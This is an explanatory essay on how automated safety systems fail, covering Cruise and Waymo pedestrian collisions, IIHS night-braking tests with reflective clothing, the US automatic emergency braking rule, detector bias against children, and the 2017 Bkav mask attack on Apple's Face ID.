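A recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, which for a driving system is often a software update. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described a defect in which the car pulls over when it should remain stationary, and stated that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". The official filing, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), covered 950 driverless systems, all with the defect.

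Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem in response. According to the company, a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new version distinguishes the cases, and it listed no change to the map or to how the software anticipates collisions between other road users. Correcting the car's response first was still a good choice, because it protects someone trapped under the car however they got there.

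After three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet with the same defect that drove 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's does, would have 2 to 20 such collisions a year.

Cruise's handling of the crash damaged the company as much as the crash itself. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. When staff briefed the DMV and federal regulators that day, they played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but did not point it out. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. The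 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees recalls, also investigated how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians more generally. It had received two crash reports and identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Santa Monica: a child between stopped cars

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving up a side street at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then ran across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. This sequence comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from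 the school and the Waymo. In earlier descriptions, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

The pedestrian fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. The Waymo stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. In San Francisco, Cruise's software had taken no more than two seconds to select a pullover, without human input.

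The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction spared her a much worse injury.

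The comparison is narrower than it sounds. Waymo put its modelled driver "in this same situation", which credits the car for its reaction and leaves aside whether it should have been doing 17 mph there at all. A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. Braking over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed, and here it removed at least:

17² − 6² = 253

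The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that began braking just as hard at the same point, but from below about 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded speeds, and a slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out. Still, it suggests that driving a mile or two per hour slower might have been enough to avoid hitting her.

The speed limit was 25 mph at the point of impact but 15 mph about 40 feet back along the Waymo's route. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* inferred that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible but far from certain, because hard braking from 17 to 6 mph takes roughly ten feet, which leaves about 30 feet in which a gently accelerating car could have gone from 15 to 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give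 the Waymo's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It asked whether the car had exercised appropriate caution near a school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the case, the investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools and whether they keep to posted speed limits. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the investigation on 9 November but reported no outcome. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

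This input was hardly unanticipated, since driving lessons routinely warn about children running out between stopped cars. Waymo says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. The remaining dispute is over how slowly a car should drive where a child can be expected but not yet detected. The collision was also the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026).

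### Dallas: a second pedestrian thrown into a driverless car

A collision in Dallas late on 7 August 2026 was much like the one in San Francisco. Police said a car hit a man crossing Maple Avenue away from a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo travelling in the opposite direction, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. He died in hospital. Both vehicles stopped, and the car's driver cooperated with police.

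According to the company's account in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), the Waymo was empty, was travelling at about 24 mph and slowed before contact. Police said nobody was at fault. Alvarez describes the man as thrown into the Waymo's path, but Westword reports that he was thrown into its side, in which case braking could have done little to help him.

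Neither account includes the split-second timings that Exponent had for San Francisco, so nobody outside the investigation can judge whether the Waymo could have reacted sooner. The Waymo stopped after the impact, and no report describes it moving again with the man underneath. This is limited evidence that it responded better than the San Francisco car, because a person who hits the side of a car is less likely to end up beneath it.

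Still, less than three years after the San Francisco collision, another company's driverless car struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. With thousands of driverless cars on the road, engineers now have to expect this kind of collision, even if they could have dismissed the first case as a freak accident.

### How driverless cars do on average

Despite these collisions, self-driving cars appear, on the available figures, to hit pedestrians much less often than human drivers do. A peer-reviewed study compared Waymo's crashes over 56 million miles without a human at the wheel with human benchmarks. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Westword notes that the study was Waymo's own. Peer review checks the methods, but the company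 supplied the analysis and much of the data.

A percentage also hides how few crashes may lie behind it. Suppose human drivers would have had 25 pedestrian crashes over some distance and the driverless cars had 2. That is 92% fewer. But a count of 2 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be as small as 71% or as large as 99%. (These counts are invented; the point is that any such percentage needs an interval beside it.)

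Waymo claims that its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and that it would expect 11 with human drivers over the same distance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). By the rule of three, zero observed crashes are compatible with a true average of up to about 3 over that distance. Three is 27% of 11, so if the human benchmark is right, Waymo's rate is very likely at least 73% lower than that of human drivers.

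A single crash would noticeably weaken that conclusion. The newspaper found that fewer than 1% of this year's driverless crashes in Los Angeles County caused a suspected serious injury. With 186 Waymo crashes reported, that presumably means one crash. That crash may fall outside the dates or definitions Waymo used, or involve another company. If it belonged in the comparison, the upper limit would rise to about 4.7 crashes and the assured reduction would shrink to 57%, which would still be a large improvement on human driving.

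Raw crash counts are a poor measure of safety. Waymo's reported crashes in the county rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew, but its overall rate has fallen from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six this year. Many of the crashes are also minor, and human drivers would probably never have reported most of those. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of this year's 186 crashes.

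Independent researchers are more concerned about where the cars have been driven. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped build a public dashboard of these crashes, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only where they are currently allowed to operate. They have been driven mostly in mild weather. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco accepts that the best systems have fewer collisions than people do, but says nobody can make that claim for the whole industry. Other sceptics point out that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents, as Cruise's meetings with regulators might suggest.

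### Why a good average can hide a serious defect

Even a flawless comparison with human drivers could miss a defect like Cruise's. If the defect causes a dangerous collision once every 100 million miles, a study of 56 million miles has a 57% chance of containing none. If it causes one every 10 million miles, the study would probably contain five or six, but they would be mixed in with other kinds of crashes.

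A fleet's average serious-injury rate could look good even with those collisions included. Waymo's human benchmark for Los Angeles is 11 serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles, or about one every 6 million miles. Using the worst end of Cruise's estimate, a fleet whose only serious injuries came from Cruise's defect would cause at most one every 10 million miles. It would beat the human benchmark and still drag people who were lying under its cars. The comparison is loose because it combines two companies and two cities, but it shows that a fleet with a good safety record can still respond indefensibly to a particular situation.

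The average is more useful to a passenger choosing between a driverless car and an ordinary taxi, but to an engineer or a regulator, a fixable defect is still a defect, however good the average is. All 950 of Cruise's driverless systems would have made the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas one human driver's bad judgment doesn't spread to other drivers. Because the systems are the same, a company can also correct the mistake across a whole fleet with one update, if the update works. NHTSA is now questioning whether the update in Waymo's school bus recall worked.

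## Pedestrians in reflective clothing: a test-track experiment

Elaine Herzberg wore a dark coat and crossed at night with a bicycle that had no side reflectors, and investigators cannot tell from a single crash how much each of these affected the software. On a test track, researchers can repeat a run with the same car, speed and crossing path, and change only the clothing. They also record the runs in which the car stops, which would seldom be recorded on a real road.

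The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, used this method to study automatic emergency braking (AEB). Volvo's City Safety, which was off during the Tempe crash, is an AEB system. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites earlier research in which pedestrian AEB cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had no benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark. Kidd and Spivey wanted to know whether brighter crosswalks or more conspicuous clothing would help.

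### Three cars, four outfits

The cars were a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from the 2023 model year. Each drove towards a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult-sized dummy crossed, in some runs from the near side of the road and in others from the far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and black trousers
- a highly reflective running jacket with black trousers
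- the black outfit with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and joints
- a white sweatshirt and white trousers

The crosswalk was either unlit or lit at 10 lux or 20 lux, and the Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. The researchers tested all 24 combinations of two directions, four outfits and three light levels with low-beam headlights. They also tested high beams in each direction, with the dummy in black and no road lighting. They drove each car up to three times in each of the 26 conditions, but ended a condition early if the car barely slowed twice in a row or almost completely stopped twice in a row.

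The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in only one of 53. A touch at walking pace counts as a hit, so how much a car slowed before impact is more informative. On average, the Honda lost 22% of its speed, the Mazda 41% and the Subaru 98%. These figures can't be used to estimate how often the cars would hit someone on the road, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions.

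IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination. These are the low-beam results for the two cars that had trouble:

| Dummy's outfit | Honda, unlit | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
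| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |

With high beams, no road lighting and the dummy in black, the Honda lost 40% of its speed and the Mazda 68%.

The Subaru stopped in time in every condition except with reflective strips at 10 lux, when it hit the dummy once after slowing by more than 80%.

Each percentage averages only about four to six runs, so a single run that changed from a full stop to no braking would move it by roughly 17 to 25 points. The Honda's drop from 95% to 62% as the light on the white outfit increased is therefore weak evidence of a real effect. The zeros for the strips are much stronger evidence, because both cars failed to slow at every light level and from both sides of the road, in about a dozen runs per car.

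The Mazda provides the clearest comparison. With 20 lux on a dummy in black, it slowed by 84%, to an average of 4 mph. With reflective strips on the same black clothes, it reached the dummy at the full 25 mph. The Honda's results are less informative because, without road lighting, it did not brake for the plain black outfit either, so the strips could not reduce its braking.

### Why strips that help drivers might hide a person from software

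Retroreflective strips send light back towards its source. A driver sits close behind the headlights, so the strips look very bright from the driver's seat. Strips on the wrists, knees and ankles also move in a way that people quickly recognise as walking, even if the rest of the body is invisible. Psychologists call this biological motion perception.

A detector that has learned from images of people in ordinary clothes may depend more on the outline of the whole body. At night, reflective strips on black clothing could appear to the camera as a few separate bright bars with almost no outline connecting them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". Their experiment showed that the strips kept the Mazda from braking, and also the Honda in the conditions where it had braked for plain black clothing, but it did not test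 this explanation.

The researchers recorded each car's speed, acceleration and position, and filmed the road and the instrument panel. These measurements could not show whether a car never detected the dummy or detected it but scored it too low to justify braking, because both failures would produce much the same record. In Tempe, the investigators had the software's own labels and predicted paths, second by second. The experiment isolates the cause outside the car much better than a crash investigation could, but provides far less information about what went wrong inside it.

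The results for the other outfits narrow the possibilities a little. Without road lighting, the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for plain black. This favours an explanation based on shape, at least for this car. If glare alone had kept the camera from detecting the pedestrian, the jacket should have been at least as bad as the strips, because it has a larger reflective area. The Honda did not respond to either the jacket or the strips, so glare and a broken outline both remain possible explanations for its failure.

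Radar did not solve the problem either. All three systems used cameras, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not say which two, but since only one car did well, at least one of the cars that failed must have had radar. Reflective tape makes little difference to a radar signal, so perhaps the software would not brake for a pedestrian unless the camera confirmed one. That would be a sensible way to prevent false alarms, but it would also stop the car from braking when the camera missed a pedestrian.

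Nobody outside the companies knows how many images of people in reflective strips the Honda and Mazda systems were trained on. But the input is hard to call unforeseeable, because road crews and emergency workers wear similar patterns every night. Kidd and Spivey had raised the possibility, citing a 2023 study, that conspicuous clothing might distort the human form a camera system is meant to recognize.

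It is still unclear whether actual workwear causes the same failure. Safety vests usually have their strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, which may preserve the outline of the body, whereas the dummy's strips were on black. The experiment also covered only three car models at one speed, with no statistical tests. In Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), Kidd said that governments should continue to recommend reflective clothing. That seems right, because the strips help human drivers, who still do most of the braking.

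### How a car can pass the usual test

In the standard IIHS pedestrian test, the adult and child dummies both wear a black shirt and blue trousers. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes three current scenarios. In the first, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, with the car travelling at 12 or 25 mph. In the second, an adult crosses in the dark, with the car at the same speeds. In the third, an adult stands near the edge of the lane in the dark, facing away from a car travelling at 25 or 37 mph. IIHS runs the night tests with both low and high beams.

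A car earns points for its average speed reduction over three runs at each speed, so it can score well without avoiding every collision. Before the clothing experiment, the Forester had earned IIHS's highest night rating, "superior", and the CR-V had earned "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. In the experiment, with low beams and no road lighting, a CR-V did not slow at all for a dummy in black. IIHS does not explain the difference, but a score that averages several speeds, scenarios and headlight settings can hide a complete failure in one of them.

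The standard test never includes reflective strips, so a system could stop every time for a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers and still have a serious weakness with other clothes. Kidd and Spivey worry that the standard dummies may even encourage carmakers to design for the dummy. They recommend that testing organisations add outfits that change how conspicuous the dummy is and what shape it appears to have.

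Experience with night testing supports adding reflective clothing to the ratings. When IIHS introduced night ratings, eight of the 12 vehicles that received a basic rating or no credit had received superior or advanced ratings by day, according to FenderBender's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. People were already driving these cars at night, but the daytime test could not reveal the problem. IIHS now says that carmakers are working on night performance in response to its ratings. Adding reflective clothing would probably prompt similar work, though a physical track can accommodate only a few outfits and simulations can include many more.

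### The federal braking rule

In May 2024 the US regulator NHTSA issued a stricter test in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which will require AEB on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The rule's text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires pedestrian braking to work from about 6 to 45 mph. In the tests, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy, so slowing down but still hitting it counts as failure.

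| Dummy | What it does | Car's speed (mph) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Crosses from the right | 6–37 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult | Crosses from the left, faster | 6–37 | Daylight |
| Child | Crosses from behind two parked cars | 6–31 | Daylight |
| Adult | Stands in the lane, facing away | 6–34 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult | Walks along the lane, away from the car | 6–40 | Daylight and dark |

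In the dark tests, the track can have no more than 0.2 lux of light apart from the car's own headlights, and the car has to pass with low beams and again with high beams. These tests would work well to identify a car that does not brake for an ordinary dummy on an unlit road. They do not include a pedestrian who crosses from the left at night, as Herzberg did.

The tester may choose any speed within each range, so a carmaker cannot pass by tuning the system to 12 and 25 mph. But the procedure does not vary the clothing on its two dummies, an adult and a child, which are specified in a separate part of the regulations. Unless those specifications include reflective strips on the limbs, a car could pass every test and still drive into someone wearing them. The most direct remedy would be to let the tester choose the outfit from a published range too.

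The rule also requires tests for false alarms. A car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when driving between two parked cars. If a carmaker trained its software to brake for any group of bright bars, its cars might brake for pedestrians in reflective strips but also for road signs and barriers. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports complaints from truck drivers about automatic braking for the shadows of overpasses and for guardrails on bends.

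The rule is not yet binding on new cars, and most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, sued in January 2025 after NHTSA granted only part of the industry's requests for changes. The court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

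On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until the agency takes public comments and issues a final rule, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. The other changes the announcement describes concern speed tolerances and how systems detect their own malfunctions, and neither would expose a problem with reflective clothing.

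NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that 2025-model cars still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The carmakers say the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The Subaru's results show that a 2023 family car could already brake reliably in the dark, but only at 25 mph. At 37 mph, the rule's top test speed for a pedestrian crossing in the dark, a car needs about 2.2 times that stopping distance under the same braking. The experiment therefore does not refute the carmakers, and their main complaint is about stopping for other vehicles at up to 62 mph.

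CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the extension unnecessary. They have a reasonable case. NHTSA has estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. By the end of 2023, carmakers had already put some form of AEB on at least 95% of their new cars without a mandate, so the rule would add a minimum standard of performance, and AEB performs worst in low light. Consumers will also wait longer for official comparisons, because NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to its new-car assessment programme by one model year.

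### Children and skin tone

Pedestrians also differ from the standard adult dummy in size and skin colour. *Fairness testing* checks whether a system makes more errors for some groups of people than for others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), an early fairness study, tested eight pedestrian detectors, state of the art at the time, on four datasets. It calculated the miss rate for each group, which is the share of people in the images whom a detector failed to find.

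The average miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. This appears to mean percentage points, because the researchers measured bias as the difference between two miss rates. In that case, a detector that missed 30 adults in 100, for example, would miss about 50 children in 100. All eight detectors did significantly worse on children. Average miss rates were similar for people with dark and light skin, and for men and women, although an average can hide differences under particular lighting.

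A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, which may account for some of the gap. Children may also be rarer in the training images, or more often half hidden behind adults and parked cars. These causes are harder to separate in a collection of street images than on a track, where researchers can put a small dummy and a large one in the same place.

The figures describe detectors from 2023 working on recorded images, and a moving car gets many chances to detect the same child, so they should not be read as failure rates for cars on sale now. They are still a good reason to test how well cars detect children in difficult conditions, but both IIHS and the federal rule use the child dummy only in daylight.

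## Face ID and the Bkav mask, 2017

A road worker's reflective strips may confuse a car by accident, but someone who holds a mask up to another person's phone has chosen that input because it might make the system fail. Security researchers call this a *presentation attack*, or spoofing, which means showing a biometric sensor a fake so that it accepts the fake as someone else. Apple expected such attacks when it released the iPhone X on 3 November 2017 with Face ID, which unlocks the phone by recognising its owner's face. A week later, the Vietnamese security firm Bkav (2017) announced that it had made a mask that could defeat Face ID.

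### From a glance to an unlocked phone

Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), a white paper published that month, describes the steps. When someone raises the phone or taps the screen, the camera system looks for a face. The software first checks that the eyes are open and looking at the phone, which makes it harder to unlock the phone by holding it over a sleeping owner. Users can turn this attention check off, and it is off by default for users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader.

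The phone then projects more than 30,000 dots of infrared light onto the face. An infrared camera takes a flat picture and also reads the dots, which the software uses to build a depth map. A photograph is flat, so its depth map should distinguish it from a real face. The phone takes the pictures and depth maps in a random order and uses a dot pattern specific to that device, presumably to stop an attacker from feeding it a recording.

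The software then turns these captures into a list of numbers that represents the face. It compares this list with the one it stored at enrolment, when the owner set up Face ID by showing the phone their face in various poses. Face ID does this matching with neural networks, which are trained programs that Apple developed using over a billion images.

Apple trained a separate neural network to detect photos and masks. Help Net Security's *How Apple’s Face ID works, learns, and protects* noted that Apple gave no details on how this network works, and Apple's later documentation, *Facial matching security*, still covers it in one sentence.

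A mask therefore has to get past an attention check, a matching network and an anti-spoofing network. The phone requires the passcode after five failed attempts, after a restart, or if nobody has unlocked it for 48 hours.

Apple put the chance that a random person could unlock someone's iPhone X at about 1 in 1,000,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for its fingerprint reader, Touch ID. It warned that the odds were different for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. Relatives soon triggered false accepts without any deliberate spoofing. Korosec (2017) reported in *Mom’s iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old’s Face* that a ten-year-old boy had opened his mother's phone. The Wall Street Journal got past Face ID using eight-year-old identical triplets, according to KQED's *Security Firm Says Extremely Creepy Mask Cracks iPhone X's Face ID*.

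### The masks that Apple trained against

At the launch event in September 2017, Apple executive Phil Schiller said the company's engineers had worked with professional mask makers and make-up artists in Hollywood. He showed a photograph of lifelike masks and said the team had used them to train the neural network.

Apple had anticipated mask attacks, collected examples of them and built a component to stop them. This was a stronger precaution than any Uber's engineers took for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But Wired's *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (2017) pointed out that Schiller never said all the masks had failed to unlock the phone.

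Even if Face ID had rejected every mask Apple tried, that would be limited evidence about other masks. A network should reject the masks it was trained on. Apple may have held some back for testing, as developers normally do, but those would still resemble the training masks if the same artists made them in the same ways. Apple has not published how many masks it used, how they varied or how often the network rejected them.

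### Three announcements in November

Bkav said it began work on 5 November, when its iPhone X arrived. Its team first scanned an employee's face for about five minutes with a handheld scanner, according to Wired's *Hackers Claim to Break Face ID a Week After iPhone X Release* (2017). A thief could hardly do that without the owner noticing. The mask combined a 3D-printed frame, a sculpted nose and flat printed eyes and lips, and it cost about $150. On 10 November Bkav released a video in which the employee uncovers the mask on a stand and the phone facing it unlocks.

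At a press conference in Hanoi on 15 November, Bkav demonstrated the mask again and explained why it thought the mask worked. It said tricking the phone had taken around nine or ten hours. Bkav described the work as a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible but not that it is practical. It advised national leaders, billionaires and the heads of large companies to be careful, but did not consider ordinary users likely targets.

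On 27 November Bkav released a video of another mask, which it called the "artificial twin" and priced at about $200. In the video, according to MacRumors' *iPhone X Face ID Again Unlocked With Mask* (2017), an employee resets Face ID, enrols his own face and shows that the attention check is on. He unlocks the phone with his face and then immediately with the mask, without a failed attempt in between. Bkav extended its warning to everyone and said Face ID was not secure enough for business transactions. It also claimed that a room fitted with cameras could capture the necessary measurements from an unsuspecting visitor in seconds, but it reported no test of this.

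### A face between real and fake

At the press conference, Bkav's vice president of cyber security, Ngo Tuan Anh, argued that Apple had trained the network wrongly. Apple had used many real faces and many masks by professional artists, so the network could recognise a completely real or completely fake face. He said a "half-real half-fake" face could fool it.

This is a reasonable account of how a classifier might fail. Suppose the anti-spoofing network gives each face a score from 0 to 100 for how real it appears. Real faces in the training data score between 85 and 100, and complete masks score between 0 and 20. A threshold of 50 separates the two groups perfectly, and so does a threshold of 70. If a composite mask scores 60, a phone with the lower threshold accepts it and a phone with the higher one does not. Apple could not have discovered the difference by testing on real faces and complete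 masks, because both thresholds would get a perfect result. (The scores are invented. A real network combines a large number of measurements, which leaves far more room between the groups.)

Bkav's phrase is imprecise, though, because no part of its mask was real. The company presumably meant that some parts of the mask looked like a living face to the infrared camera and others did not. Wired's masks were closer to half real in the ordinary sense, since the wearer's eyes could move behind holes in them, but none of them fooled Face ID. If Bkav's explanation is right, whether a mask works must depend on which parts of the face look real, and Bkav did not say which parts those were.

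Face ID also unlocks or refuses without displaying a score, as Wired found. An experimenter whose mask is refused cannot tell whether the attention check, the matching network or the anti-spoofing network caused the refusal. Bkav could therefore see that a mask worked, but could not confirm that it worked by falling between two groups in Apple's training data. In its announcement of 27 November, Bkav said that a change of material had fooled the AI "at higher scores", but did not explain how it had measured any scores.

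Another possible explanation is that the phone wasn't checking the eyes closely. Researchers at the security firm WatchGuard suggested on its blog, Secplicity, that enrolling a face with glasses might have made the phone pay less attention to them. Marc Rogers, a Cloudflare security researcher who had been among the first to break Touch ID, told Wired that he would find it most surprising if fixed, printed eyes could deceive the phone. WatchGuard's suggestion is a little more plausible because researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, later got past the attention check by putting doctored glasses on the phone's owner. If glasses were the cause, the weakness would have had little to do with Apple's collection of masks.

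Bkav also pointed out that Face ID recognises its owner with half the face covered, so an attacker has to copy only the other half. Apple says it designed Face ID to work with scarves, hats and many sunglasses. This is again the trade-off between false rejects and false accepts, because if the owner can cover part of the face, an attacker may not need to copy that part accurately.

Confirming Bkav's explanation would take two sets of tests. An outside laboratory would first have to show that the masks work, using phones it had bought itself, several people's faces and fresh enrolments, and counting every attempt. It would then have to compare masks of the same face that differed only in how many of their parts looked real. If complete fakes failed and composites passed consistently across different people's faces, the explanation would be well supported. Apple could settle the matter more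 directly by checking its network's training data and the score the network gave a composite. It could also retrain the network with some composites and test it on others. Apple declined to comment on Bkav's claim in 2017.

### Could the phone have learned the mask?

Sceptics had good reason to doubt the mask of 10 November because Face ID's stored data change with use. Apple explains that after a successful unlock, the phone may keep the new measurements for a limited number of further unlocks. If it rejects a face that almost matched and the user enters the passcode straight away, it captures the face again and adds the result to its stored data. This helps the phone recognise an owner who has just shaved off a beard, but someone who kept showing it a mask and then typing the passcode might gradually train it to accept the mask.

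Bkav said it followed a strict rule of "absolutely no passcode" while making the mask. If so, the phone could not have adapted after near misses. It could still have adapted after the mask unlocked it, but that unlock would already have been the false accept Bkav claimed.

Bkav's second argument that the phone had not learned the mask is less convincing. The phone did not unlock when the team moved the mask to a different position or angle, and Bkav argued that a phone that had learned the mask would accept it anywhere. But enrolment covers many poses, while adaptation after a near miss adds one capture, so a phone could plausibly learn a mask from one angle and still reject it from another.

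It is also unclear how Bkav kept to its rule through hours of failed attempts, since the phone should have demanded the passcode after five. The employee could perhaps have unlocked the phone with his own face before each fifth failure, if a success resets the count. Bkav replied only that the limit matters in a real attack but not in a proof of concept.

Anh demonstrated the mask to Reuters several times, and it appeared to work each time, according to the agency's report in Fortune, *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017). He declined to set up the phone again from scratch, saying that the phone and mask had to be at very specific angles and that the mask needed refining, which could take up to nine hours.

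It is odd that a finished mask would need refining again after a new enrolment of the same face. An innocent explanation is that each enrolment produces slightly different numbers, so a mask that only just passed against one set might fail against the next. In that case, Bkav had fooled one phone after one particular enrolment, which is much less than its announcement implied. According to Alibaba Cloud's retelling of a Wired report, Bkav said it had re-enrolled the employee's face before trying the mask that succeeded. Nobody outside the company witnessed this, and Rogers said at the time that he could not rule out a trick.

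The video of 27 November answers most of these doubts. MacDailyNews (2017) had asked whether Bkav had really enrolled a human face, whether the phone had learned the mask, and whether the attention check was off. The employee addresses all three. Wired added a note to its original report calling the new demonstration more convincing.

However, Bkav filmed its own phone, and viewers cannot tell how many takes it recorded. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one success in one trial excludes only success rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level. If Bkav recorded many takes and released the best, the true rate could be even lower.

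Bkav also had a commercial interest in the result, because it makes a smartphone, the Bphone. It addressed the question of whether it was attacking a competitor by saying that it had worked in security long before it made phones. Its researchers had indeed broken the face recognition on several makes of laptop almost a decade earlier. That record makes an outright fake less likely, but Bkav's phone business is still a good reason to want independent confirmation.

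### Wired's masks and Forbes' head

Shortly before Bkav's attempt, Wired spent thousands of dollars, much more than Bkav, trying to fool Face ID. The magazine hired a make-up artist who cast a reporter's face and made masks in five materials, with thousands of eyebrow hairs inserted individually. None of the masks unlocked the phone.

Bkav's explanation could account for Wired's failure. Wired had made detailed masks of the whole face, probably much like the ones Apple had commissioned in Hollywood, and Apple's network should have been best at detecting those. But Wired's failure would also be expected if Face ID resisted masks in general and Bkav's result was a fluke or a trick, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

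In December 2018 the Forbes reporter Thomas Brewster tried to unlock five phones with a life-size 3D-printed copy of his head. A studio in Birmingham, England, photographed him with 50 cameras at once and charged just over £300 for the model, according to MacRumors' *3D Printed Head Fools Android Face Recognition, iPhone X 'Impenetrable'* (2018). The head unlocked all four Android phones (a Samsung S9, a Samsung Note 8, an LG G7 ThinQ and a OnePlus 6), though some more easily than others. It never unlocked his iPhone X. The Loop's *We broke into a bunch of Android phones with a 3D-printed head* (2018) quotes Brewster as saying that LG warned users during setup about turning on face recognition.

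A printed head is roughly the right shape, so a depth map alone should not have exposed it. The iPhone probably rejected it because it failed the attention check or its surface looked wrong in infrared, which shows the value of checking more than shape. However, the rejection does not test Bkav's claim, because the head was a complete fake, the kind of object Bkav said Apple's network could recognise.

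### No replication, but two later repairs

No independent team is known to have repeated Bkav's result. Reuters had found none by January 2019, according to MacRumors (2019), and the British security company Sophos (2021) also knew of none.

Wish Wu, a researcher at the Chinese payments company Ant Financial, came closest. The security conference Black Hat Asia accepted his talk on bypassing Face ID for its March 2019 event after he persuaded its review board that he could do it. Ant Financial then asked him to withdraw the talk, calling the research incomplete, and he agreed. He said he could reproduce the bypass only on the iPhone X and under certain conditions, and not on the newer XS and XS Max.

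Two and a half years later, Apple fixed a flaw that Wu had reported. *CVE-2021-30863*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, states that "a 3D model constructed to look like the enrolled user" might pass Face ID. Apple corrected this in iOS 15 "by improving Face ID anti-spoofing models". iMore's *Apple says it has improved Face ID security* lists the affected phones, from the iPhone X to the iPhone 12. They include the XS, on which Wu's earlier method had failed.

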